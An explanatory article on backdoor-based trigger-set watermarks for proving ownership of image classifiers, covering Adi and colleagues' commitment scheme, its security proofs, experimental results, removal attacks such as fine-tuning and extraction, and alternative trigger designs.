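# Backdoor and trigger-set watermarks for proving ownership of a neural network through queries

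## What a trigger-set watermark is and what it is meant to prove

A trigger-set watermark is a set of secret inputs, each with an assigned answer that the owner of a neural network trains the network to give. The answers are arbitrary, so a network that somebody else trained should match them only by luck. If a rival product matches nearly all of them, the owner has evidence that the product was derived from the owner's network. Map publishers have long used a similar device, adding a street that does not exist so that they can recognize copies of their map.

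Owners want such evidence because a good network is expensive to train but easy to copy. An insider can leak the file, an intruder can take it from a server, and a customer can pass it on in breach of the licence. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020) describes a watermark as a way for the owner to recognise a stolen model and claim copyright after the theft. A watermark does not prevent the theft itself.

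### Classifiers and backdoors

The simplest network to mark is a classifier. It takes an input, such as a photograph, computes a probability for each class on a fixed list, and answers with the most probable class. These probabilities depend on the network's weights, or parameters, which often number in the millions. Training sets the weights using correctly labeled examples. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples not used in training.

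A firm that sells the use of a classifier often keeps the weights private. Customers send inputs to its servers and receive answers, which researchers call black-box access; white-box access means being able to read the weights. A thief can run a stolen model in the same way, so the owner sees only the answers of the suspect model, the one the owner believes somebody copied or derived from theirs. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, expect such a thief to refuse white-box access unless there is litigation. Evidence that the owner can get from the model's answers is therefore useful.

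To plant a backdoor, a trainer deliberately teaches a network to give wrong answers on certain chosen inputs while behaving normally on all others. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) presented this as an attack. The paper's street-sign classifier mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever the stop sign carried a special sticker, but its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point. A customer who had paid someone else to train the network and checked only its accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor. Backdoors work because neural networks usually have more parameters than their task requires, which leaves room for extra associations. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) proposed that owners plant backdoors in their own models as watermarks.

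### One case in four steps

Suppose a firm owns a classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes of animals and vehicles. To mark it, the firm picks 100 abstract images unrelated to these classes and gives each a label drawn at random from the ten, so an abstract picture may be labeled "automobile". The firm keeps these images and labels, called the trigger set, secret. It then trains the classifier on the trigger set and its ordinary photographs together. When a competitor later launches a similar service, the firm sends it the 100 images and counts how many answers match the labels. The share that matches is the suspect model's trigger accuracy.

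An exact copy has the same weights, so it gives the same answers and produces close to 100 matches. An independent model, trained for the same task without the firm's model, was not trained on these images. It still assigns each one a class, and the firm's randomly drawn label will match that class about one time in ten, so the count should be near 10. This holds even if the independent model puts nearly every strange image in the same class. Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* that the randomness comes from the owner's choice of labels, whatever biases the suspect model has.

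When Adi and colleagues ran this experiment, unmarked classifiers matched 7 of the 100 labels on a ten-class task and 1 on a hundred-class task, while marked classifiers matched all 100 on both. The mark did not visibly reduce accuracy on the ten-class task, which was 93.8 percent with the mark and 93.4 percent without it.

The third step is a change to the training objective, which Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, write in its general form:

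$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[L(f_\theta(x), y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{D_W}\big[L(f_\theta(x_w), y_w)\big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $L$ is the loss, $D$ is the ordinary training data and $D_W$ is the trigger set. The first term is the average loss on ordinary examples, and a network trained on that term alone has no watermark. The second is the average loss on the triggers. $\lambda$ sets how much the triggers count. If it is too small, the network may fail to learn them, and if it is too large, the network can do worse on its ordinary task. Owners often control the triggers' influence through how frequently they appear in training instead. Adi and colleagues added two trigger images to each batch of 100 ordinary ones, and Poursiami and colleagues repeated each trigger until the repetitions amounted to 1 percent of the ordinary data. The owner can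 embed the watermark while training from scratch or by continuing to train a finished model.

### Two kinds of trigger

The sticker on the stop sign and the 100 abstract images are both backdoors. The sticker is a pattern trigger, a fixed mark that changes the network's answer on any input carrying it, including photographs the network never saw in training. Each abstract image in the trigger set is a memorised trigger, which means the network has learned its label individually and that label can't be predicted from the labels of the other images. Memorising is enough for an owner because, as *T2S* (2026) notes, the inputs used in training can be used again at verification, whereas an attacker's backdoor typically has to work on new inputs. Some watermarks still use pattern triggers. In *OVLA*, for example, Fu and Li (2023) add the pattern to any set of inputs and test ownership on those,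 which they regard as the more general method.

Because networks generalise, a watermark that uses a pattern trigger also responds to many patterns that resemble the original, as Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *SEW*. An outsider can reconstruct one of these similar patterns from the model and use it to train the watermark away. Anyone who has a working pattern can also change the model's answers at will, a risk that memorised triggers largely avoid.

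Triggers also differ in content. An abstract image is an out-of-distribution trigger for an animal classifier because it is unlike anything the task involves. A photograph of a dog with the assigned label "truck" would be an in-distribution trigger.

### The accuser, the suspect and the judge

The number of matches convinces the owner, who knows where the trigger set came from, but a third party does not have that information. Anyone could query a competitor's model on 100 arbitrary images, write down its answers and present the list as a trigger set, which the model would match perfectly.

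Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, set out a procedure that closes this gap. An accuser claims that a suspect's model derives from the accuser's own, and a judge tests the claim. Before any dispute arises, the accuser publishes a commitment, a cryptographic value that fixes the trigger set and the model at a given date without revealing them. When the accuser later opens it, the judge checks that

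- the accuser's own model gives the assigned answers;
- the suspect model's trigger accuracy exceeds a decision threshold, which the judge fixed before receiving any claim;
- the commitment matches the trigger set and the model that the accuser has now revealed;
- the commitment is older than any that the suspect has made.

The judge needs only query access to the suspect model, and the suspect doesn't have to know about the test. However, Liu and colleagues found ways for a dishonest accuser to pass every check when accusing an innocent suspect.

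A trigger set alone shows only whether the mark is present, so researchers call it a zero-bit mark. The commitment links the mark to the accuser's name. A multi-bit mark itself contains a readable message, such as the owner's identity.

### Marks in the weights, and identification without a mark

The first watermark for neural networks, introduced in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017), is a string of bits written into the weights of one layer. As in the objective above, training minimizes the ordinary loss plus $\lambda$ times an extra term, but here the extra term depends directly on the weights rather than on the network's answers. To read the mark, the owner multiplies the layer's averaged weights by a secret matrix and checks the signs of the results, reading a negative number as 0 and anything else as 1. A network that carried 256 such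 bits had a test error of 7.97 percent, against 8.04 percent without them. The method stores a long message with almost no loss of accuracy, but reading it requires the weights, which a thief has every reason to withhold.

Fingerprinting, unlike watermarking, adds nothing to the model. The owner searches for inputs on which the finished model already behaves distinctively. These can be adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that this model makes an error that other models do not. Fingerprinting cannot reduce accuracy because it does not change training. It also works on models that are already in circulation. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) describes a critical limitation of watermarks, which is that an owner cannot add one after a model has been released or leaked.

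Fingerprints can struggle to tell models apart because two networks trained independently for the same task tend to behave alike. *UniReFP* (2026) warns that fingerprints built on natural inputs may separate such models poorly. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) treats it as an open question how a fingerprint can withstand changes to the model without ever falsely identifying an independent model as a copy. A random label on an abstract image has a clear advantage because an independent model would produce that label only by chance.

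The terminology is unsettled. Many papers on language models use "fingerprinting" for planted triggers, a usage that *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) calls misleading.

### What can happen to the copy

A thief who expects a watermark will try to remove it. If the thief has the model's weights, the obvious method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further, usually on new data or at a low learning rate (in small adjustments). Honest customers also fine-tune licensed models to adapt them to their own data, so a watermark can fade without an attack, as Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*. The thief can also try pruning, which is ordinarily used to make a model smaller. It removes the weights or neurons that seem to matter least, for instance by setting weights to zero.

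Model extraction needs no access to the weights. The thief sends the model many ordinary inputs, records the answers, and trains a new network on them. This procedure is called distillation when a teacher model's outputs serve as training targets. Extraction requires far more data and computation than fine-tuning, and Qiu and colleagues doubt that many thieves would bother, since anyone with such resources could train a model honestly.

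Extraction is still a serious problem for the basic scheme. Poursiami and colleagues gave ordinary neural networks 50 triggers each and then simulated both kinds of theft on four datasets. Fine-tuned copies still matched between 49.7 and 50 triggers on average. Extracted copies agreed with the original on 91 to 99 percent of ordinary inputs but matched only 3 to 8 triggers, about as many as expected by chance. The thief had never queried the original network on the kind of unusual inputs used as triggers, so the new network did not learn them. A simple trigger set is therefore evidence that somebody copied the weights, but much weaker evidence that somebody copied the behaviour.

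### Requirements, and why they conflict

Authors draw up different lists of what a watermark should achieve, and they name the items differently. Five requirements recur.

| Requirement | Other names | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged accuracy | fidelity, function preservation | The marked model does its ordinary task about as well as an unmarked one |
| Few false positives | integrity | Independent models stay below the decision threshold |
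| Survival under modification | robustness, persistence, unremovability | A copy stays above the threshold after fine-tuning, pruning or extraction |
| Resistance to forged claims | unforgeability, non-ambiguity | Only the true owner can produce a trigger set that passes the judge's test |
| Secrecy | security | Outsiders cannot find the triggers or tell that the model has a mark |

Setting every weight to zero removes any watermark, but it also destroys the model. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Watermarking in Secure Federated Learning*, therefore count a watermark as robust if the attack that removes it leaves the copy useless.

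No scheme can maximize all five at once. Survival, for example, conflicts with avoiding false positives. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) observe in *SoK* that survival alone is trivial for a zero-bit mark, because a test that always reports a watermark would never miss a stolen model, but it would also flag every honest developer's model. Raising the detection threshold protects honest developers but makes it easier for a thief who has weakened the mark to escape detection.

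The trade-off between a watermark's survival and the model's accuracy is harder to manage. Hu and colleagues compared several schemes on a ten-class image task where an unmarked model reached 94.6 percent accuracy. They set the threshold so that the test would wrongly flag 5 percent of innocent models. Abstract-image triggers lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, but the test identified only 20 percent of fine-tuned copies. With MEA-Defender, whose triggers resemble ordinary data, the test identified every fine-tuned or distilled copy, but accuracy fell by 17.7 points. Hu and colleagues were promoting their own scheme, and their 20 percent figure for abstract images conflicts with the near-perfect survival that Poursiami and colleagues measured. Ngo and colleagues describe the same disagreement across the wider literature on fine-tuning.

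Hu and colleagues' explanation is still plausible. A classifier that returns only a label can convey at most $\log C$ of information per answer, where $C$ is the number of classes. For a photograph of a dog, the correct label uses all of that, so a mark that requires a different label must replace the correct one. An abstract image has no correct label, so marking it doesn't force the network to give a wrong answer. But the ordinary task doesn't depend on what the network has learned about abstract images, so a thief can erase the mark without harming the copy's performance on that task.

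Longer messages are also harder to preserve. According to *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021), the most direct way to protect a message is to spread it over many weights, which quickly uses up the room for more bits.

Finally, keeping the triggers secret conflicts with using them to persuade somebody else. In the plain version of the test, the owner has to show the triggers to a judge, and Adi and colleagues note that this is safe only while the judge is honest and keeps them private. Anyone who obtains the triggers can train a stolen copy to answer them differently. Each query also passes through the suspect's servers, where a thief who watches for odd inputs may recognise an abstract trigger image and withhold the expected answer.

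## How a backdoor becomes a watermark

Comparing hashes, which are short values computed from a file's contents, is usually enough to recognise a copied file, but not a copied neural network. A little fine-tuning changes the weights, and therefore the hash, while the network performs its task as well as before. Adi and colleagues instead tied ownership to the network's answers on a secret trigger set, which they expected to survive small changes to the weights. They also wanted evidence that a dishonest claimant could not fake. In their view, the weight-based watermark of Uchida and colleagues did not address fraudulent claims, and its key worked only once, because anyone who had seen it could remove the mark.

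The scheme combines a backdoor with cryptographic commitments. It has three algorithms: KeyGen creates the secret, Mark trains it into the model, and Verify tests a suspect model for it.

### KeyGen, Mark and Verify

In KeyGen, the owner samples $n$ trigger inputs and gives each one a wrong label. The labels must be wrong because any accurate model would reproduce correct ones. An abstract image has no correct label, so any label counts as wrong. The owner then commits to every input and every label separately, which makes $2n$ commitments.

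To commit to a value $x$, the owner draws a random string $r$, computes $c = \mathrm{Com}(x, r)$, for instance with a cryptographic hash function, and hands over only $c$. To open the commitment later, the owner reveals $x$ and $r$, and anyone can check that they produce $c$. A commitment scheme needs two properties:

- Hiding means that $c$ tells an outsider nothing about $x$. The random string is essential here. Without it, an outsider could compute the commitments to all ten possible labels and see which one matched.
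- Binding means that the owner cannot find a different value that also fits $c$, and so cannot swap a label after committing to it.

The triggers, their labels and the random strings form the marking key, which the owner keeps secret. The $2n$ commitments form the verification key, which the owner publishes.

Mark, the training step, starts from a finished model or trains a new one. The resulting network misclassifies at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs and fails to give the assigned label for at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the triggers. MPAI, a standards organisation, illustrates the effect with an image unrelated to any of a network's ten classes. The unmarked network labels it "frog" with 10 percent confidence, the lowest possible for the top label among ten classes, while the marked network labels it "truck" with 97 percent confidence.

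Verify receives both keys and the suspect model, and accepts the claim only if three checks succeed:

1. Every assigned label is wrong for its input.
2. Every published commitment opens to the input or label that the owner has now revealed.
3. The suspect model gives the assigned label on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the triggers.

The owner has to publish the verification key before any dispute, because binding prevents changes only after the commitments are made. An accuser who waited could commit to answers already collected from the suspect model. Adi and colleagues suggest posting the key on a time-stamped public record such as a blockchain.

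### Four security properties

Adi and colleagues require the scheme to have four properties. They define the last three as games that an attacker with limited computing time must have only a negligible chance of winning.

- Functionality-preserving: the marked model is about as accurate as the unmarked one.
- Non-trivial ownership: the attacker knows the method but not the model, and prepares a key pair in advance. The attacker wins if Verify accepts those keys for the owner's model.
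- Unremovability: the attacker receives the marked model, the verification key and the correct label for any ordinary input. The attacker wins by producing a model that is about as accurate as the original but fails Verify.
- Unforgeability: the attacker receives the same material but not the marking key. The attacker wins by producing a marking key that fits the owner's published commitments, together with a model that passes Verify with it.

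Unforgeability protects only the owner's commitments. A thief could plant a second trigger set in the stolen model and publish new commitments to it. Adi and colleagues call this ownership piracy. Ideally the thief's mark would be easy to remove, but this conflicts with the general requirement that marks be hard to remove. Adi and colleagues therefore left piracy out of their theory and studied it by experiment.

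### The theorem and the assumption behind it

By the theorem, KeyGen, Mark and Verify together have all four properties if a secure commitment scheme and a "strong" backdooring algorithm exist, ordinary inputs vastly outnumber the triggers, and the judge is honest.

A backdooring algorithm is strong if it meets two conditions. Two independently drawn trigger sets must almost never overlap, which is easy to arrange, and the backdoor must be persistent, meaning hard to remove without knowing the triggers. Adi and colleagues define persistence by comparing removal with training. If a procedure removes the backdoor from the marked model in time $t$ and keeps the model accurate, the same procedure must also turn any other model, even a useless one, into an accurate model in time $t$. Removing the backdoor is then no easier than training a new network. They could not require that nobody can produce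 an accurate model without the backdoor, because anyone with enough data and computing power can train one from scratch.

The proof handles each property separately. For accuracy, the $n$ triggers add at most $n/|D|$ to the error rate, where $|D|$ is the enormous number of possible inputs.

In the proof of non-trivial ownership, the binding property forces the attacker to fix the labels before seeing the model. Adi and colleagues assume that a network's answer on an input without a correct label is random, so each guess succeeds with probability $1/|L|$, where $|L|$ is the number of classes. On ordinary inputs, the model is usually right and the attacker's labels must be wrong, so few of them can match the model's answers. This last step assumes that the attacker's chosen inputs are typical, and Liu and colleagues exploit that assumption to make false ownership claims.

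Unforgeability depends only on the security of the commitment scheme. A forger would have to open the owner's commitments without knowing their contents, which would break the scheme.

Unremovability is the hardest property to prove. Adi and colleagues suppose that an attacker can remove the watermark much faster than anyone can train a model. They then replace the published commitments, one at a time, with commitments to an unrelated trigger set. Because the commitments hide their contents, the attacker's results stay practically the same, so the attacker must be removing the backdoor using the model alone, without help from the verification key. By persistence, the same procedure could then turn a useless model into an accurate one in the same short time. Adi and colleagues assume that no procedure can do this, so no such attacker exists.

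The cryptography therefore ensures that publishing the commitments does not help a thief. Adi and colleagues assume that the backdoor itself is hard to remove, and do not prove that this holds for a network trained on random labels. Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the persistence claim as "not supported with proofs" and report removing such marks completely. Ngo and colleagues similarly object that the designers of most backdoor watermarks claim robustness "with little theoretical guarantee".

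There is also reason to doubt the assumption. A removal procedure starts with a stolen model that already performs its task well, so it might erase the triggers quickly even if it could not make a useless model perform well. In that case, the backdoor is not persistent in the required sense. The definition also assumes an attacker with little time but unlimited correct labels, whereas a real thief may have plenty of computing power and little labelled data. Adi and colleagues acknowledge that one could restrict labels instead, but they chose to restrict time because their cryptographic tools are secure only against attackers with limited time.

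In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) later proved a narrower kind of persistence. They build a backdoor from a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can produce valid signatures, and show that it survives gradient descent, the method used to adjust weights in ordinary training and fine-tuning. The result applies only to networks constructed for this purpose. It does not cover networks that have memorised random labels, or other ways of modifying a model.

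### Proving ownership more than once

Verify needs the marking key as input, so whoever runs it learns the triggers and could use them to erase the mark. Adi and colleagues call such a scheme privately verifiable. They summarise the problem in their conference slides as "Proving ownership gives WM [watermark] away".

Adi and colleagues consider this acceptable when a trusted judge settles the dispute. *Knowledge-Free Black-Box Watermark and Ownership Proof for Image Classification Neural Networks* (2022) dismisses all zero-bit watermarks as impractical, partly because an eavesdropper may record the evidence from one ownership proof and use it to defeat the next. That conclusion seems too strong, since an owner can limit what a single test reveals.

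The simple way to prove ownership more than once is to plant several trigger sets and reveal a different one in each dispute. The owner draws the images and labels independently, so revealing one set gives no information about the others. The number of tests is limited because the network can memorise only so many triggers before its accuracy suffers.

To allow an unlimited number of tests, Adi and colleagues use zero-knowledge proofs, which convince somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The owner would prove that the published commitments contain triggers on which the suspect model gives the assigned labels. Verify's first check is an obstacle because a person has to see the images to confirm that the labels are wrong. Without that check, an owner could commit to ordinary photographs with correct labels and claim ownership of any accurate model.

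Adi and colleagues get around the problem by sacrificing some of the triggers:

1. The owner commits to $4n$ triggers instead of $n$.
2. A hash of all the commitments selects about half of them. The owner cannot choose the selection directly, because changing any commitment changes the hash.
3. The owner opens the selected half in public, and anyone can check that those labels are wrong. Each correctly labelled trigger has an even chance of exposure, so the probability that more than $n$ of them remain hidden is negligible.
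4. The owner trains the model on the unopened triggers only, about $2n$ of them.
5. In a dispute, the owner proves in zero knowledge that the suspect model gives the committed labels on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of these.

With $n = 100$, for example, the owner would commit to 400 triggers, reveal about 200 and train on the rest, at least half of which would almost certainly be genuine. Because some of these may not be genuine, the guarantee loosens from an error share of $\varepsilon$ to $2\varepsilon$, but a larger trigger set tightens it again.

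In the zero-knowledge version, the owner and the verifier both need the suspect model's weights, because each has to write the test as a circuit that includes the model's computation. The ordinary Verify uses only the model's answers. A thief who allows only query access can therefore block the zero-knowledge test.

Adi and colleagues left an efficient version as an open problem. *ZKROWNN* (2023) describes a working system for a related task. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) reports that ZKROWNN's proofs are about 128 bytes long and that anyone can check one in under a second. But ZKROWNN extends DeepSigns, which embeds the watermark in one internal layer and extracts it with a secret input, so it does not prove how many labels match. It also assumes that the owner follows the protocol honestly, which is a strong assumption when the owner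 is a party to the dispute.

### Planting the mark in practice

Adi and colleagues experimented with ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, and three collections of photographs: CIFAR-10 with ten classes, CIFAR-100 with a hundred, and ImageNet with about 1.3 million training images in roughly a thousand classes. The triggers were the 100 abstract images described earlier. The team tried adding two, four or eight to each training batch, and two worked best. They suspect that larger numbers slow learning by disturbing batch normalisation, a step that rescales values inside the network using averages over the batch.

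Even with two triggers per batch, the network trains on each trigger much more often than on each ordinary photograph. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so in one pass through them in batches of 100, the network trains on each photograph once and each trigger about ten times. Over all 60 passes, it trains on each trigger about 600 times.

| Network | Test accuracy (%) | Trigger accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
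| CIFAR-10, unmarked | 93.42 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, marked from scratch | 93.81 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, marked after training | 93.65 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100, unmarked | 74.01 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100, marked from scratch | 73.67 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100, marked after training | 73.62 | 100 |
| ImageNet, unmarked | 66.64 | 0 |
| ImageNet, marked from scratch | 66.51 | 100 |

On these tasks, the mark changed test accuracy by less than 0.4 points in every case, and sometimes raised it. An owner can also mark a finished model as completely as a new one, and the two differ only when somebody tries to remove the mark.

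### Fine-tuning and a second owner

Adi and colleagues simulated a well-equipped thief, who had as many training examples as the owner and trained for as many passes. The thief fine-tuned the model in one of four ways:

- adjusting only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class labels;
- adjusting all layers;
- replacing the last layer with random weights and training only that layer;
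- replacing the last layer with random weights and training the whole network.

Models trained with the watermark from the start kept roughly the same trigger accuracy in all four tests. Models marked after training did no better in any test and sometimes did much worse. On CIFAR-100, their trigger accuracy fell sharply when the thief replaced the last layer and retrained the whole network. An owner therefore gets a more durable watermark by including it from the start of training than by adding it just before release.

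In these tests, Adi and colleagues fine-tuned at the last and lowest learning rate of the original training. That rate was 0.001, because training began at 0.1 and they divided the rate by ten every 20 passes. (The example commands in their released code use 0.01.) A low rate makes the attack milder because it changes the weights slowly, which gives memorised answers a better chance of surviving. Real thieves can choose a higher rate, and later independent tests have examined the effect.

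To study ownership piracy, Adi and colleagues took models marked from scratch and planted a second set of 100 triggers, using as many training passes as for the first set. They then fine-tuned all layers, with and without replacing the last one. The original mark survived and its trigger accuracy improved, while accuracy on the newer set dropped significantly. This fits the earlier result, since a pirate can only mark a model that somebody else has already trained. It also suggests that fine-tuning could show which mark came first, although a judge would need a copy of the weights. A dated commitment can show this without the weights, if the owner published one in time.

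### Moving the model to a new task

A thief may also adapt the stolen network to a different task, which usually means new classes and a new output layer. The model can then no longer output the trigger labels. Adi and colleagues therefore saved the original output layer and put it back for the test. They also retrained all the other layers, because if only the output layer had changed, restoring the original would undo all the changes. In the CIFAR tests, they retrained on STL-10, another ten-class set of photographs, for 20 passes.

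| Original task | New task | Accuracy on new task (%) | Trigger accuracy (%) | Expected by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 81.87 | 72 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 77.3 | 62 | 1 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 90.53 | 24 | 0.1 |

Fine-tuning the ImageNet model on ImageNet again left trigger accuracy at 100 percent. Transferring it to CIFAR-10 lowered trigger accuracy sharply, leaving 24 matches. Those are still very hard to attribute to luck, because an unrelated thousand-class model would be expected to produce almost none.

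These figures support a narrower claim than the fine-tuning results do. Restoring the old output layer requires access to the suspect model's internals, so an owner who can only send queries could not run this test. The transferred models would also fail Verify as Adi and colleagues define it. If $\varepsilon$ is the marked model's own error rate, Verify requires at least 94 matches out of 100 for the CIFAR-10 model, 74 for CIFAR-100 and 67 for ImageNet, and all three fall short. The surviving matches count as evidence only under a more lenient rule, based on how unlikely such a score would be for an independent model. Adi and colleagues left open how much a thief can change a model before it stops being the owner's.

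## Trigger inputs from outside the model's task

A classifier gives an answer on every input, but ordinary training determines only its answers on inputs that resemble the training examples. For a network that sorts animals and vehicles, nearly all possible images are unlike those examples, including static, handwriting and a horse with a logo across it. An owner can choose the network's answers on such inputs without changing the answers customers pay for, so these triggers reduce accuracy only a little.

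Adi and colleagues use abstract images as triggers, and several other designs also use inputs from outside the model's task. The designs differ in which inputs the owner uses, how the owner chooses the labels, and whether the network learns a pattern or memorises single inputs.

### Logos, noise and handwriting

Zhang, Gu and colleagues at IBM proposed three kinds of trigger in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* (2018). Four of the same researchers describe them in a patent, *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), using an image classifier as the example.

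The owner first chooses a source class and a different target class, say automobile and airplane. The owner then copies some automobile images from the training data, alters each copy, and relabels the copies "airplane". The network trains on these together with the unaltered images, so it has to learn that the alteration changes the answer. The three kinds of trigger are:

- **Meaningful content.** The owner adds the word "TEST" as a logo to the automobile images. This is a pattern trigger. The owner needs to keep only the logo, with its position, colour and font, and can make new triggers from other automobile images.
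- **Noise.** The owner adds Gaussian noise, meaning random values drawn from a bell curve. The patent allows for two outcomes. If the network memorises the specific noise, only the owner's noise produces "airplane". If it generalises, any noise with the same distribution does. The second outcome is riskier, because an ordinary grainy photograph of a car might then get the wrong label.
- **Unrelated images.** The owner adds images from another domain, such as a handwritten "1", and labels them "airplane". No source class is involved. When many such images share one label, the network can learn the shape of the digit, so new handwritten 1s may also work. This makes the trigger closer to a pattern than to Adi and colleagues' abstract images, which each have their own random label.

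To check a suspect service, the owner sends it trigger images and checks whether it labels them "airplane". One input is not enough for a ten-class task, though the patent describes it as sufficient, because a model that answered at random would return "airplane" one time in ten. Further queries also add less evidence than they seem to when every trigger has the same label. An independent model that happened to classify handwritten 1s as airplanes would give the expected answer every time. The logo trigger is less prone to this problem, since an independent model should usually still recognise the automobile.

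Marc Stoecklin, one of the IBM researchers, told VentureBeat that all three kinds were "100 percent effective" on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. He also said that the method does not work on offline models and does not protect against model extraction through queries.

*Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques* (Chen, Rouhani and colleagues, 2018) rebuilt the three schemes with 20 triggers each and obtained less even results. Zhang and colleagues had given no decision threshold, so Chen and colleagues required 80 percent trigger accuracy. All three kinds of trigger survived fine-tuning. When somebody else planted a second watermark in the same model, only the unrelated images remained detectable on every task. Pruning a small CIFAR-10 network made the logo undetectable, while the noise was the most resistant to pruning. The paper's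 ImageNet pruning results are contradictory, with consistently high detection in the text but zero detection for all three kinds in a figure caption.

### Rarely used regions inside the network

An image that looks strange to a person may still produce activations (the numbers that each layer of the network computes from the input and passes on) close to those of real automobiles. Training the network to give that image a different label may then also change the labels it gives to automobiles.

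Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, in *DeepSigns*, therefore choose triggers by measuring activations. Besides a mark in an internal layer, DeepSigns includes a separate mark that an owner can check through queries. The owner plants it in a finished network:

1. Pass the training data through the network, record the activations near the output, and compress them to fewer dimensions.
2. Generate a random image and count how many training examples have activations within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its own. If the count is below a limit, the image lies in a rarely used region and becomes a candidate. Otherwise, replace it with a new one.
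3. Give each candidate a random label. Collect 20 times as many candidates as the final trigger set needs, so 400 for a set of 20.
4. Fine-tune the network on the candidates and some ordinary training data, at a tenth of the original learning rate, until it gives nearly all the assigned labels.
5. Keep only candidates that the marked network labels as assigned and the original network did not. Draw the final set from these at random.

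The owner stores the chosen images and their labels. These are memorised triggers, since random labels on random images leave no common pattern to learn. Step 5 discards triggers whose assigned label the original network already gave by chance. Independent models may give some of the same labels as the original network, so discarding these triggers should also lower those models' scores on the trigger set.

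Rouhani and colleagues set the maximum number of mismatches so that an independent model, which matches the random labels only by chance, would pass less than once in a thousand tests. With 20 triggers and ten classes, a suspect model must match at least 8 labels (fewer than 13 mismatches). With ImageNet's thousand classes, 2 matches are enough. This is far more lenient than the 80 percent that Chen and colleagues required of IBM's triggers, and makes a damaged mark much easier to detect.

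Chen and colleagues, who include all three DeepSigns authors, also compared the accuracy of networks before and after watermarking. The figures for Zhang and colleagues are averages over the three kinds of trigger.

| Network | Adi and colleagues (%) | Zhang and colleagues (%) | DeepSigns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 98.54 → 97.48 | 98.54 → 98.51 | 98.54 → 98.61 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 80.60 → 80.18 | 78.47 → 77.53 | 78.47 → 81.48 |
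| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 91.42 → 91.36 | 91.42 → 91.65 | 91.42 → 92.03 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 74.73 → 74.73 | 74.73 → 74.09 | 74.73 → 73.83 |

No design lost much more than one point. Rouhani and colleagues attribute the gains to a regularising effect, where a little added noise keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. The three-point gain on the small CIFAR-10 network may just be due to the extra training.

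Using triggers from outside the task is probably not the only reason the accuracy loss is small. A fourth scheme in the comparison lost more than 14 points of accuracy on the Wide ResNet. Its triggers were slightly altered ordinary images, but Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to training on only those 20 images. The three schemes in the table kept ordinary data in the training mix, which helps preserve the network's answers on ordinary inputs.

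### A class of its own

All these designs use the classifier's existing labels. To get a marked automobile classified as "airplane", training has to extend the airplane region into the automobile region. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting IP of deep neural networks with watermarking*, instead add a new label for the triggers, so a ten-class network gets an eleventh class. They argue that this "will not twist the original decision boundary" (the border between regions with different labels) and helps the network learn the triggers' features.

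The owner stores a set of altered inputs and checks whether the suspect model puts them in the extra class. Because the inputs share a perturbation and a label, the network can learn the perturbation as a pattern. In tests on three datasets, Zhong and colleagues found that the method outperformed existing schemes in accuracy and verification when the perturbation was weak or the trigger set was small.

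An extra class has an advantage as evidence because an independent ten-class model has no eleventh label to return by accident. But it is also easy to spot, since a thief who has the weights can count the outputs and notice one that ordinary inputs never activate. The thief can then delete that output or return the second most probable class instead. The mark is therefore better suited to catching a careless copier than one who expects a watermark.

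### Searching for patterns that unmarked models ignore

With pattern triggers, the owner must choose how visible to make the pattern. A bold logo can hide the object and cause an unmarked model to give a wrong answer, possibly the assigned one. A faint pattern avoids such false positives, but fine-tuning can erase the watermark more easily. *Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking* (Guo and Potkonjak, 2019) uses a search algorithm to choose where to place the pattern on the image.

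They tried two patterns. One is a logo $P$ blended into an image $X$ as $(1-\alpha)X + \alpha P$, where $\alpha$ sets its strength. The other is a "key", a scatter of coloured pixels added to the image, whose values can encode the owner's identity. For each candidate pattern, they count the images that an unmarked network $f_0$ still classifies correctly:

$$\max_{P} \; \big|\{(X, y) \in D : f_0(g(X, P)) = y\}\big|$$

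Here $g(X,P)$ is the image with the pattern added and $y$ is its true label. For the logo, the score also includes a small bonus for strength, because stronger patterns survive better.

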